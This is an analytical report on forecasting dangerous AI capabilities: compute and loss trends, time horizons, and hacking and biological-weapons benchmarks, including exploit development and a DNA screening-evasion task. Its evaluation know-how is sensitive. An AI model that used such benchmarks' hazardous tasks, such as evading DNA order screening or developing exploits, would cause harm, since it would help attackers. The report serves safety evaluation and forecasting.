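Training compute was already a poor guide to ability across model families in the data that Ruan and colleagues collected, as five of their models show. Guessing on MMLU gives a score of about 25%.

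| Model | Training compute (10²¹ operations) | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 23 | 58% |
| Llama-2-7B | 84 | 44% |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 168 | 62% |
| Falcon-40B | 240 | 57% |
| BLOOM | 387 | 31% |

BLOOM used 17 times as much compute as Phi-2 and scored little better than chance. The comparison makes Phi-2 look somewhat more efficient than it was, because its developers trained it on text generated by other models, and its compute total leaves out the compute used to generate that text.

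In the second equation, a new training recipe amounts to a new family, with its own θ and ν. The forecaster doesn't know these values until the developer has trained several models with the new recipe. Suppose the old recipe would give a planned model a 50% chance of success on some task, and the new recipe turns out to have the same effect as tripling the model's compute. The true chance would then be 62% at AgentBench's slope, 72% at the slope of word unscrambling, and 93% at the slope of three-digit subtraction.

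Algorithmic improvements now seem to matter more than growth in compute. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Public estimates of their compute have typically been too high, so an outside forecaster would have put the wrong compute figure into an outdated formula. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so it may drive progress indirectly, by enabling the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

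Better algorithms also complicate forecasts within one laboratory, because some help large models much more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a new design cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ operations and by a factor of 4 at 10²⁵. A developer who measured the gain on the small model and assumed it was the same at every scale would underestimate the large model's effective compute by a factor of 3.6.

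Ruan and colleagues counted only pretraining compute, because later training was a small fraction of the total for the models they studied. Reasoning models may use a larger share of their compute for reinforcement learning, so leaving it out is no longer safe.

A developer can avoid some of these problems by using pretraining loss in place of compute, since the loss already reflects better data and algorithms. But the developer then has to predict the loss, and its trend changed abruptly in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, examines figures that OpenAI published for 13 models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured how well each base model predicted a fixed set of OpenAI's own code that it had kept out of training. The measure is log-perplexity, the average negative log-probability that the model assigned to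 each token. It fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. A developer who extended the earlier trend would have badly underestimated the later models.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the faster pace will last. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post, argues that it may be a single catch-up. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research in a few months. If so, the line should flatten again, but it should stay steep if the pace of research has increased lastingly. The 13 models fit both explanations, which imply very different forecasts for 2027.

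Even a correct forecast of the loss would leave ability uncertain, because the two have changed pace at different times. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best ECI score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and reinforcement learning became important. OpenAI's loss kept falling slowly for almost two more years. When it began to fall faster, in 2026, the ECI continued on its existing trend.

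*METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), from the Swedish news site Techkoll, describes METR's hypothesis about the second mismatch, which is that models may differ in how well they use several output tokens. Loss measures the prediction of one token at a time, whereas a benchmark score can depend on a long chain of written reasoning, so a model might get better at predicting tokens without improving equally on benchmarks. A simpler possibility is that the two measures cover different things, since the loss comes from one company's models and code, while the ECI combines many developers and subjects.

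These results suggest using compute or loss to predict a hazardous capability mainly when comparing models trained with the same recipe. Across recipes, the new model's own benchmark scores are a better basis for prediction, but they require at least an early version of the model.

### Looking for earlier signs

The curves above can't be fitted when every existing model fails the task. One solution is to train small models on the task directly. Charlie Snell, Eric Wallace and colleagues found in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) that fine-tuning, or additional training on examples of a task, makes the ability appear in smaller models than it otherwise would. They fine-tuned models on varying amounts of data, then extrapolated to the case of almost no data. On standard language benchmarks, this sometimes predicted whether models trained with up to four times as much compute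 would have the ability. To use this method for a dangerous task, a developer would have to collect dangerous training examples and create models that are better at the task, which would be a serious problem if anyone stole them.

Another approach is to watch for signs of a coming ability inside a model while it trains. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried this with induction, the ability to recognize a sequence that has appeared before and continue it the same way. Earlier research had found that a simpler component, which passes on information about the previous token, forms first, so Howe used its appearance as a warning that induction would follow.

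Howe trained 30 tiny models with identical settings except for their random starting values. Induction appeared after between 5,650 and 7,400 training steps. The alarm came a median of 975 steps earlier, or about 15% of training. Its timing almost perfectly predicted the order in which the models acquired the ability (rank correlation 0.977). The best threshold on training loss predicted the order equally well but gave only 50 steps' notice. The small improvements in copying that preceded the jump were unrelated to its timing. Partial success on a dangerous task might likewise be poor evidence of how soon full success will follow.

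Checking the method for false alarms requires runs in which the ability never appears. Howe made such runs by removing repeated sequences from the training text or by using a network too shallow for induction, and the method gave no false alarms on them. Howe then designed an artificial language in which the early component was useful for another reason, and the method gave false alarms in all ten runs where induction was impossible. Requiring an early trace of copying at the same time removed all ten.

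The timing rule broke too when the training recipe changed. Halving the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model, more than doubled the gap between alarm and ability, and so did halving the batch size, the amount of text per step. Howe replaced the fixed gap with a proportional one:

time of emergence ≈ 1.19 × time of alarm

If the alarm went off at step 5,000, the ability would be predicted to appear at about step 5,950, with a range from 5,550 to 6,800. Howe fixed this rule in advance and tested it on five new runs with a new learning rate. In all five, the ability appeared within the predicted range.

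These experiments tested one simple ability and ran on a single consumer graphics card. The early component also appeared before induction in public checkpoints from three families of larger models, though none had more than about a billion parameters. Applying the method to hacking or virology would require knowing which internal component comes first, and Howe notes that most capabilities of concern have no known precursor. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the underlying problem: developers specify how models learn but not what they learn. Frontier developers also usually train each large model only once, so they have no similar runs for calibrating the timing, and no runs lacking the dangerous ability for measuring false alarms.

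## Predicting hacking ability and long autonomous work

Hacking and long software tasks offer the best check on whether general traits can predict a dangerous capability, because testers have results for many generations of models. The two are closely related. The AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates that a human expert would need 14 hours for one of its simulated attacks on a company network, so a model that loses track of the task after an hour of work would not finish it. Testers also measure progress in both areas by the time human experts need for a task.

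### Measuring ability in human working time

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a stated probability, where length is the time human experts take. It describes how hard the task is rather than how long the model runs, since models usually work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and security to attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. For some tasks it has no reliable times and uses an expert's estimate. The AI model then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

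log-odds of success = α − β × log₂(t)

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, in minutes, α is higher for more capable models, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At the 50% horizon the log-odds are zero, so t = 2^(α/β). If α is 3 and β is 0.5, the 50% horizon is 2⁶ = 64 minutes. An 80% success rate requires log-odds of 1.39, so the same model's 80% horizon is about 9 minutes.

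This is an item response model that uses the logarithm of human time as the measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested that substitution on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 models. They allowed the relation between human time and difficulty to be curved, and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The curve predicted results on held-out groups of tasks better than a straight line did on all 12 of their measures. The longest tasks take people about 30 hours, and the relation could be unusually flat or steep beyond that.

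A model's success rate can vary widely among tasks as long as its 50% horizon. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that when a model attempted the same task several times, all the attempts had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if each attempt had been an independent draw. So even if a model's horizon implies that it would succeed at about half of all attacks of a certain length, its true success rate on a particular attack is probably close to 0% or 100%.

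### From a capability score to a horizon

METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model and skips some releases altogether, so a way of estimating horizons from published benchmark scores would be useful. Ho and colleagues built one from the capability scale C that they had fitted to 38 benchmarks. They took the models for which METR had published horizons, fitted a straight line between C and the logarithm of the horizon on about 60% of them, and predicted the other 40%. On those held-out models, R² was 0.85. The formula, with the horizon in minutes, is

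time horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

The formula predicts a horizon of 3.8 minutes for GPT-4, which has a C of 1.60, and METR's estimate is 4 minutes. For GPT-5, with a C of 2.65, the formula predicts about 3 hours. METR first estimated 2 hours 17 minutes and later, with more tasks, 3 hours 23 minutes. Because the formula is exponential, an error of 0.1 in C changes the predicted horizon by about 45%, and an error of 0.2 doubles or halves it.

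Single benchmarks mostly predicted horizons less well. Across the 18 with enough data, the median R² was 0.62. The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², meaning its predictions were worse than giving every model the average horizon. This is surprising because most of METR's tasks involve writing software. The result may be partly chance, since few models had both scores, but it is a reason not to choose a predictor only because its subject seems relevant. The mathematics benchmark FrontierMath had an R² of 0.97, but the researchers do not put much weight on it because it was based on only about ten models.

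The R² of 0.85 is good, but Ho and colleagues chose the held-out models at random, which is an easier test than forecasting a new generation of models. The wide range of time horizons, from minutes to hours, also makes a high R² easier to reach.

The fit may also be close because C and the horizon are nearly the same thing. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each model's plain IRT ability from METR's data and rescaled it, and the results were almost identical to METR's horizons. A regression of horizon on C would then relate a general ability estimated from many benchmarks to an ability estimated from one set of software tasks. The close fit is evidence that software ability follows the general factor, but converting that ability into hours adds little further evidence.

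That conversion works only where human time predicts how hard a task is for AI. METR found similar exponential trends in other domains but very different horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. It found a low correlation between human time and AI success on video tasks. *BRIDGE* (2026) proposes estimating task difficulty from AI models' own results and calibrating it to human time, so that each new benchmark does not need its own study of human workers. This would make horizons cheaper to estimate, but a forecaster would still have to show that human time and difficulty for AI are correlated in the hazardous domain.

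### A forecast for Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, before METR had published a horizon for it. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) forecast that horizon from benchmark scores that developers had reported. Donahue combined these into an IRT score for each model, then related the IRT scores to the logarithm of METR's horizons for 19 earlier models. The main forecast used only the 14 from the era of reasoning models. Mythos Preview had an IRT score of 186.6, almost ten points above Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time.

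| Method | Predicted 50% horizon (hours) |
|---|---|
| Straight line, 14 reasoning-era models | 16.4 |
| Quadratic curve, same 14 models | 16.1 |
| Straight line, all 19 models | 15.9 |
| Line with one bend, all 19 models | 16.8 |
| Logistic curve, all 19 models | 11.8 |
| Power law, all 19 models | 10.1 |
| Quadratic curve, all 19 models | 27.1 |
| Cubic curve, all 19 models | 7.7 |
| Six single benchmarks, each used alone | 5.4 to 18.1 |

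The straight line through the 14 models had an R² of 0.977. When Donahue left out one model at a time and predicted it from the others, the median error was 9%. These figures make the 16-hour forecast look more certain than it was. A standard 95% prediction interval, calculated from the same 14 points, runs from about 11 to 25 hours, and even that ignores any error in the IRT scores and METR's horizons.

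The 9% is also an average over models in the middle of the data. Opus 4.6 is a better test of predicting the next model, because it was at the top of the scale, as the next model would be. A line fitted to the other 13 models predicts 8.3 hours for Opus 4.6, about 30% below the 12 hours METR had measured. Donahue suggests that Anthropic may have optimised that model for autonomous work. If so, the relationship the line describes would also depend on who built the model, like the "Claudiness" that Epoch AI found in its benchmark data.

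The page containing Donahue's forecast is dated 7 April but mentions a Meta model released on 8 April, so Donahue must have written or changed part of it later. The date therefore doesn't prove that the forecast came before METR published its result. It very probably did, because the page describes the result as unpublished and METR added Mythos Preview to its own page on 8 May.

METR's result was at least 16 hours, with a reported interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. This appears to match the prediction well, but METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, because few of them are that long. According to METR's explanation in The Decoder, a technology news site, measurements in this range can still show that a model is much more capable than its rivals, but they do not support precise comparisons or extrapolations.

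The interval is so wide that almost any reasonable forecast would have fallen inside it. Its upper end is 6.5 times its lower end, a gap of 2.7 doublings, or about eleven months of progress if horizons double every four months. It excludes only the cubic curve and the lowest single-benchmark predictions in the table. A forecast made without Mythos Preview's benchmark scores could have done as well. Assuming no progress since Opus 4.6 gives 12 hours, and assuming two more months of growth at the four-month doubling rate gives 17. The result therefore can't show that using the benchmark scores improves on extrapolating from dates alone.

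One published forecast fell outside the interval. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a blog post, started from Anthropic's capability index. By Anthropic's steepest estimate, the index rose 4.28 times as fast between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview as it had before. The post therefore treated the two months between the models as 8.6 months of normal progress. It assumed that the time horizon doubles every three months, which raised it from 12 hours to 87. Donahue also relied on a jump in a general index, but the post's horizon was five times as long. Much of the disagreement was about how to convert index points into hours, and METR's result is evidence against the higher conversion.

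The data behind the regressions are uncertain too. In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. Adding tasks later narrowed the interval to between 2.7 and 10.7 hours, but the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Comparisons between models are probably more reliable than these intervals suggest, because a set of tasks that happens to be easy raises every model's horizon.

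METR also tested an early version of Mythos Preview, while Donahue used the scores Anthropic published with the April announcement. The April version was much better at hacking, and if it was also better at software, Donahue's forecast and METR's measurement were for different models. Testing the regression on several later models would be better, but Nguyen and Fithian describe METR's plot as ending with Mythos Preview. METR is working on longer tasks.

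### Trends in hacking ability

AISI applies the time-horizon method to hacking, using a "narrow" suite of self-contained tasks in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It reports 80% horizons. It also limits how much text a model can process on each task, which keeps results comparable over time but understates what models can do. Under these conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

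AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025, AISI estimated the horizon's doubling time at 8 months. By February 2026 it had lowered the estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. A year of growth multiplies the horizon by 2.8 at the earlier rate and by 5.9 at the later one. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

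AISI had checked that no single model determined the February estimate. Leaving out any one model gave a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This check is useful for testing an estimate of the past trend, but it cannot detect a later change of pace, and the narrow range would have made a forecaster overconfident.

It is hard to say how far the two models beat the trend, because only six of AISI's tasks take experts eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, so the upper error bar on its estimate is very large. AISI does not know whether the two models were an isolated break from the trend or the start of a faster one.

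Independent studies agree more closely on how fast ability grows than on its level. Sean Peters, a software engineer, fitted IRT curves to five hacking benchmarks and found a doubling time of about 5 months and a 50% horizon of 6 minutes for the best models. Peters (2025) later listed the study's weaknesses: models had only one attempt, AI had helped to estimate the human times, and all the longer tasks came from capture-the-flag competitions. The work led to Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit, and a new study with ten professional security experts.

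Lyptus Research's new study found that horizons had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex reached a 50% horizon of about three hours. That is 30 times the figure in Peters's first study, a rise that would take about two years at a doubling time of 5 months. Peters used a method that METR published in March 2025, so less than a year separates the two groups of models. Most of the gap is therefore probably due to how the studies ran the models and estimated human times. A forecast of when models will manage a ten-hour attack depends on the starting horizon as well as the doubling time, so two studies with nearly the same doubling time could give dates more than a year apart.

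Epoch AI's security index, Cyber-ECI, does not use data on how long tasks take humans. On this index, Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of trend (with a 90% interval of 3 to 13) and GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead (with an interval of 1 to 5). Both intervals exclude zero, so neither lead is likely to be due to chance.

Much of Mythos Preview's lead on the index comes from ExploitBench, ExploitGym, AISI's simulated networks and a test on smart contracts, which are programs that hold money on a blockchain. ExploitBench and ExploitGym appeared after Anthropic announced the model, so a forecaster in March 2026 would have had to use older benchmarks, including two on which Mythos Preview later scored close to the maximum. Even with a perfect method, the forecaster could not have predicted the later index exactly.

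The date of a jump can depend on which test the forecaster watches. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' security skills, reported in *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* that leading models scored near zero on the hardest tasks until mid-2025 and about 60% by late that autumn. Irregular had recorded this sharp rise months before Mythos Preview. Its figures mix different model generations and setups, so some of the rise may come from better tools given to the models.

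Performance on simulated network attacks also improved steadily and then jumped. In the AI Security Institute's 32-step attack on a simulated company network, the average number of steps completed with a fixed budget rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o in August 2024 to 9.8 for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. A newer version of Mythos Preview then completed the whole attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It could use up to ten times that budget, but the institute had found that a tenfold increase improved earlier models' results by at most 59%, too little to explain the difference.

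A harder simulation produced an even sharper contrast in December 2026. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models solved it in every completed run with their safeguards switched off, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A forecaster who counted only complete solutions would have seen only zeros before GPT-6 Astra, with no trend to extrapolate.

### Whether general ability would have predicted the jump

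A forecast from latent traits can succeed even when a trend over time fails. Suppose hacking ability always follows general ability, and a new model is a year ahead of schedule in general ability. Its hacking scores will be far above the trend line, but the right formula will still predict them from its general score. AISI and Epoch AI compared Mythos Preview's hacking scores with the trend over time, but no published analysis appears to have compared them with what its general ability would predict.

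Such an analysis would not be hard to design. Using models released before April 2026, the analyst would fit the relation between hacking scores and a general index that contains no hacking tests, then use it to predict Mythos Preview's hacking score from its general score. If the prediction matched the measured score, the jump would be part of a general improvement, but if it were much too low, the domain-specific factor would account for the difference.

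Published figures allow a rough estimate of how far Mythos Preview was ahead of the earlier trend. Anthropic reported a "striking leap" over Opus 4.6 on many benchmarks. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reads the general scores off Anthropic's graph as about 153 for Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos Preview. At the earlier pace of 15.7 points a year, that eight-point gain would have taken about six months. The two announcements were only two months apart, so Mythos Preview was about four months ahead. Using Anthropic's steepest estimate of the change in pace, it was about six and a half months ahead.

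The hacking lead was 7 months, so the general leap could explain more than half of it, or nearly all. The interval of 3 to 13 months is consistent with either share, and also with a large contribution from hacking skill alone. The comparison is also inexact because Anthropic compared the model with its own earlier models, while Epoch AI compared it with models from all developers.

Individual benchmarks make the jump look more dramatic. ExploitGym asks models to turn 898 known flaws into working exploits. Within two hours per task, Opus 4.6 succeeded on 15 and Mythos Preview on 157, according to Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*. These are success rates of 1.7% and 17%. Whether eight points of general ability could produce such a rise depends on the benchmark's slope:

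| Assumed slope per index point | Predicted score for Mythos Preview |
|---|---|
| 0.08, as on WeirdML | 3% |
| 0.21, as on ARC-AGI | 8% |
| 0.32 | 18% |

These predictions start from Opus 4.6's score and treat a point on Anthropic's index as equal to a point on Epoch AI's, which is only approximately true. General ability alone could account for the result if ExploitGym is about 1.5 times as steep as ARC-AGI. That is possible, because writing exploits is a fairly specific skill and tests of a single skill can be very steep. But forecasters had to estimate the slope from earlier models, almost all of which had failed. A forecaster who knew Mythos Preview's general score in advance could have expected a rise but would have had little basis for choosing between 3% and 18%.

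Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability to general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy. "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities," wrote Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. They say the same gains also made the model better at repairing flaws.

The statement is limited evidence, because outsiders cannot inspect the training data and "explicitly" leaves room for training that came close to hacking, such as practice at debugging programs. The three skills it names are also narrower than general ability, so if Anthropic is right about the cause, tests of coding and autonomous work should predict exploit writing better than an index that gives equal weight to images or school mathematics. Mythos Preview's leap in general ability would still have been hard to foresee from outside.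 Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on Anthropic's earlier general trend.

Anthropic had little warning from its hacking tests either. Only a month before, it had written that Opus 4.6 was much better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. The model's success rate at developing exploits on its own was close to zero.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

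To attack new software, a hacker has to discover a vulnerability (a flaw that could allow unauthorised actions) and then develop an exploit (a program that uses the flaw to do damage). Models acquired these two skills at different times, so "hacking ability" is too broad a target for a forecast.

The jump was clearest in exploit development. Anthropic tested its models on flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla had fixed in a later version. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. On ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in a browser component, all the models could trigger the flaws. Mythos Preview took full control of the program in 21 of the 41 cases, and no other model did so with the same tools.

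ExploitBench gives partial credit for 16 intermediate abilities, and these scores show earlier signs of progress toward a working exploit. Cheng and colleagues found that models before Opus 4.6 got no further than triggering the flaws, while Opus 4.6 and later models completed some of the next steps. Had the benchmark existed in February 2026, it would have distinguished Opus 4.6 from models that were far from a working exploit. The partial scores would have been a good reason to test the next model early, though they would not have shown when a model would fully succeed.

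It is unclear whether models' ability to discover vulnerabilities jumped at all. Epoch AI found no benchmark of this skill that was still hard enough to separate the best models, so it counted the serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations. The count exceeded the 2025 average by 142% in April 2026 and by 262% in May. However, Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free model use to help companies search their software. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them.

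AI models probably improved more gradually at finding vulnerabilities than at exploiting them, and a smooth trend may have described their progress at finding them fairly well. The security company AISLE says that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had presented. In curl, a program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and reported four false ones, and curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better at this than earlier AI tools. However, curl had already been checked unusually thoroughly, so there may have been little left to find.

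An attack requires both finding a flaw and exploiting it, so the weaker skill limits the result. A model that found a usable flaw in 60% of programs and could exploit 1% of those flaws would complete the attack on 0.6% of programs. If a later model found flaws at the same rate but could exploit 40% of them, it would complete the attack on 24%. An analyst who predicted attacks from discovery scores would greatly overestimate the first model's success rate and miss the forty-fold increase in the second. Predicting the success rate for each skill separately and multiplying the two would avoid this, provided that tests of both skills exist and that the flaws a model finds are typical of those it can exploit.

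Long attacks also require a model to follow a plan over many steps. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which reports the AI Security Institute's (AISI's) first tests of the model, found continued improvement on capture-the-flag challenges but significant improvement on multi-step attacks. Models can also rank differently on the two kinds of test. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model at hacking when AISI tested it, performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks but only as well as the older Opus 4.5 on simulated networks. A forecast of its network performance based on its narrow-task scores would have been too high by about one model generation, even though both tests measure hacking.

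## Predicting biological and chemical weapons capability

A hacking test can come fairly close to a real attack, because real attacks also happen on computers. Testers cannot let anyone make a biological weapon to see whether a model helps, so they rely on three indirect measures. Written tests measure hazardous knowledge, computer-based tasks measure skill at planning laboratory work, and trials with human participants measure uplift, which is how much a model helps people do the work at a laboratory bench. Uplift is the closest of the three to real harm, but it takes months to measure. A model's general ability predicts its hazardous knowledge well and its planning skill less reliably. Researchers have run too few bench trials to know how well general ability predicts uplift.

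### Hazardous knowledge on written tests

*Safetywashing* was an early test of how closely hazardous knowledge follows general ability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured the general capability of 26 chat models by the first principal component of their scores on 12 ordinary benchmarks. They then calculated the rank correlation between this measure and results on WMDP, the multiple-choice test of biology, chemistry and hacking knowledge.

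The correlation was −0.875 for biology and −0.811 for chemistry. Both are negative because the researchers, like Ai2, counted correct answers as unsafe, and more capable models tended to answer more questions about hazardous material correctly.

These correlations are about as strong as those of ordinary benchmarks. The first component explained 70.8% of the variation in the 12 benchmarks, so a typical benchmark correlated with it at about √0.708 = 0.84. WMDP's biology questions correlated slightly more strongly, even though the component was calculated without them. In 2024, an analyst who knew only a model's mathematics and reasoning scores could have estimated its score on these hazardous biology questions fairly accurately.

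The result is less useful for current models. The 2024 group ranged from a model with half a billion parameters to Mixtral 8x22B, and correlations shrink when the models are all close to the frontier. WMDP also became too easy. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, OpenAI's o1 scored about 87% on it, while human experts scored 60%.

SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, has written harder tests. In April 2026 it ran four of them on a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's filters for biological content switched off.

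| Test | Subject | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Troubleshooting virology experiments | 52.0% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Common laboratory methods | 56.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Practical work on pathogens of high concern | 64.7% |
| World Class Biology | Knowledge that only a few experts have | 53.2% |

GPT-5.5 outscored every human expert on the first three tests and all but one on the fourth, where the exception had answered only two questions. In early 2025, o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties (METR, 2026). Comparisons with experts can therefore no longer distinguish the best models from one another, even though the models still get many of the questions wrong.

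General ability predicts the ranking of the leading models less accurately. On World Class Biology, the older GPT-5.2 Pro scored 63%, ten points above GPT-5.5. But it refused about 16% of the questions, which SecureBio excluded from the score. If refusals counted as wrong answers, GPT-5.2 Pro would score about 53%, level with GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4 also scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the pathogen test, but its score is based on less than 10% of the questions because it refused the rest.

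A forecaster has to decide how to treat these refusals before fitting a curve. Counting them as wrong answers underestimates a model that could have answered some of those questions correctly. Leaving them out assumes that the model would have done equally well on the refused questions, which are probably more dangerous than the rest and may also be harder or easier. Neither method is reliable for a model that refuses most of a test.

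Average scores can also hide recent progress. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied item response theory to biology benchmarks and found that many tasks no longer provide information about the best models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that the researchers consider relevant to real-world risk. Suppose every recent model solves the 70 easier questions on a 100-question test, and success on the 30 difficult ones rises from 20% to 50%. The total score rises only from 76% to 85%, although the newest model solves two and a half times as many of the difficult questions.

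SecureBio now combines its results into a Bio Capabilities Index, using the same method as the ECI. Comparing the two indexes would help show which models are unusually strong in biology for their general ability. An analyst would first have to put them on a common scale, and would learn little from the fact that both rise over time. SecureBio's tests cover only biology, so they cannot show whether the chemistry correlation from 2024 still holds.

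### Planning laboratory work on a computer

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can prepare an experiment, rather than just answer questions about one. Using software tools, the models had to design pieces of DNA that can be joined into a longer sequence, disguise a DNA order so that a supplier's safety screening does not recognise it, and write a program for a laboratory robot. Each task gives partial credit, and a perfect score is 1. The table shows the average scores for human experts and five of the eight models.

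| | DNA design | Screening evasion | Robot program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.96 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | refused | 0.90 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.91 | refused | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.94 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.73 |

All the models scored above the experts' average, but stronger models did not always score higher. GPT-5.4 scored slightly below the much older Sonnet 4 on DNA design. Opus 4.6 refused more than half of its attempts at that task and had a perfect score on the rest. Several models are so close to the maximum score that the task hardly distinguishes them.

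Models have more room to improve on screening evasion than on the other two tasks. Liu and colleagues think models found it harder because it has no published protocol, while the other two tasks draw on public documentation. Only four of the eight models gave usable scores on it, because the others refused nearly every attempt, and four points are too few to estimate how performance depends on general ability. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* suggests that it may still be the best of the three tasks for judging risk, because people were most competitive with the models on it.

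The human baselines are rather weak. Between 9 and 13 biologists spent up to five hours on each task. They had a doctorate or equivalent industry experience and at least two years of Python programming. Liu and colleagues required them to write code, although biologists normally design DNA with specialised software or by hand. Some lost points through programming errors.

The experts' scores also varied widely, which the averages don't show. Sonnet 4's score of 0.39 on screening evasion put it at the 54th percentile, ahead of 7 of the 13 experts. Since the other six scored at least 0.39 and the average for all 13 was 0.22, those seven must have averaged less than 0.1. The model was therefore well ahead only of experts who had mostly failed. A forecast that a model will "exceed expert level" on such a task could come true without the model being better than a competent specialist.

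A computer-based test can also underestimate a model's capability. Liu and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini write programs for a real laboratory robot, and all three experiments succeeded, a higher success rate than the model had in simulation. The researchers think this is because a person in the laboratory kept returning error messages to the model until the program ran, whereas in simulation the model did not always check its own work.

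### Uplift on a screen and at the bench

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested how much models help biology novices with eight sets of computer-based problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices who could use leading models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with these models also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. But the models often did better alone than the novices did with their help, so a model's own score can overstate how well a novice will do with it.

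Models of the same generation made much less difference in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. The researchers registered the main outcome in advance, and the staff assessing the results did not know each participant's group.

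The trial lasted eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. It randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their safety classifiers. Participants worked through five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks.

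| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Growing cells, one of the core tasks | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Typical task, estimated from all five | | | 1.42 (0.74–2.62) |

Only nine people completed the core tasks, four with models and five without, so the interval is very wide and includes both a large reduction in success and a doubling. The difference in growing cells just missed statistical significance (p = 0.059), though it was significant among participants who attended nearly all the sessions. The last row comes from a Bayesian analysis that the researchers devised after seeing how few people had finished. It gives an 85.5% probability that models help with a typical task of this kind.

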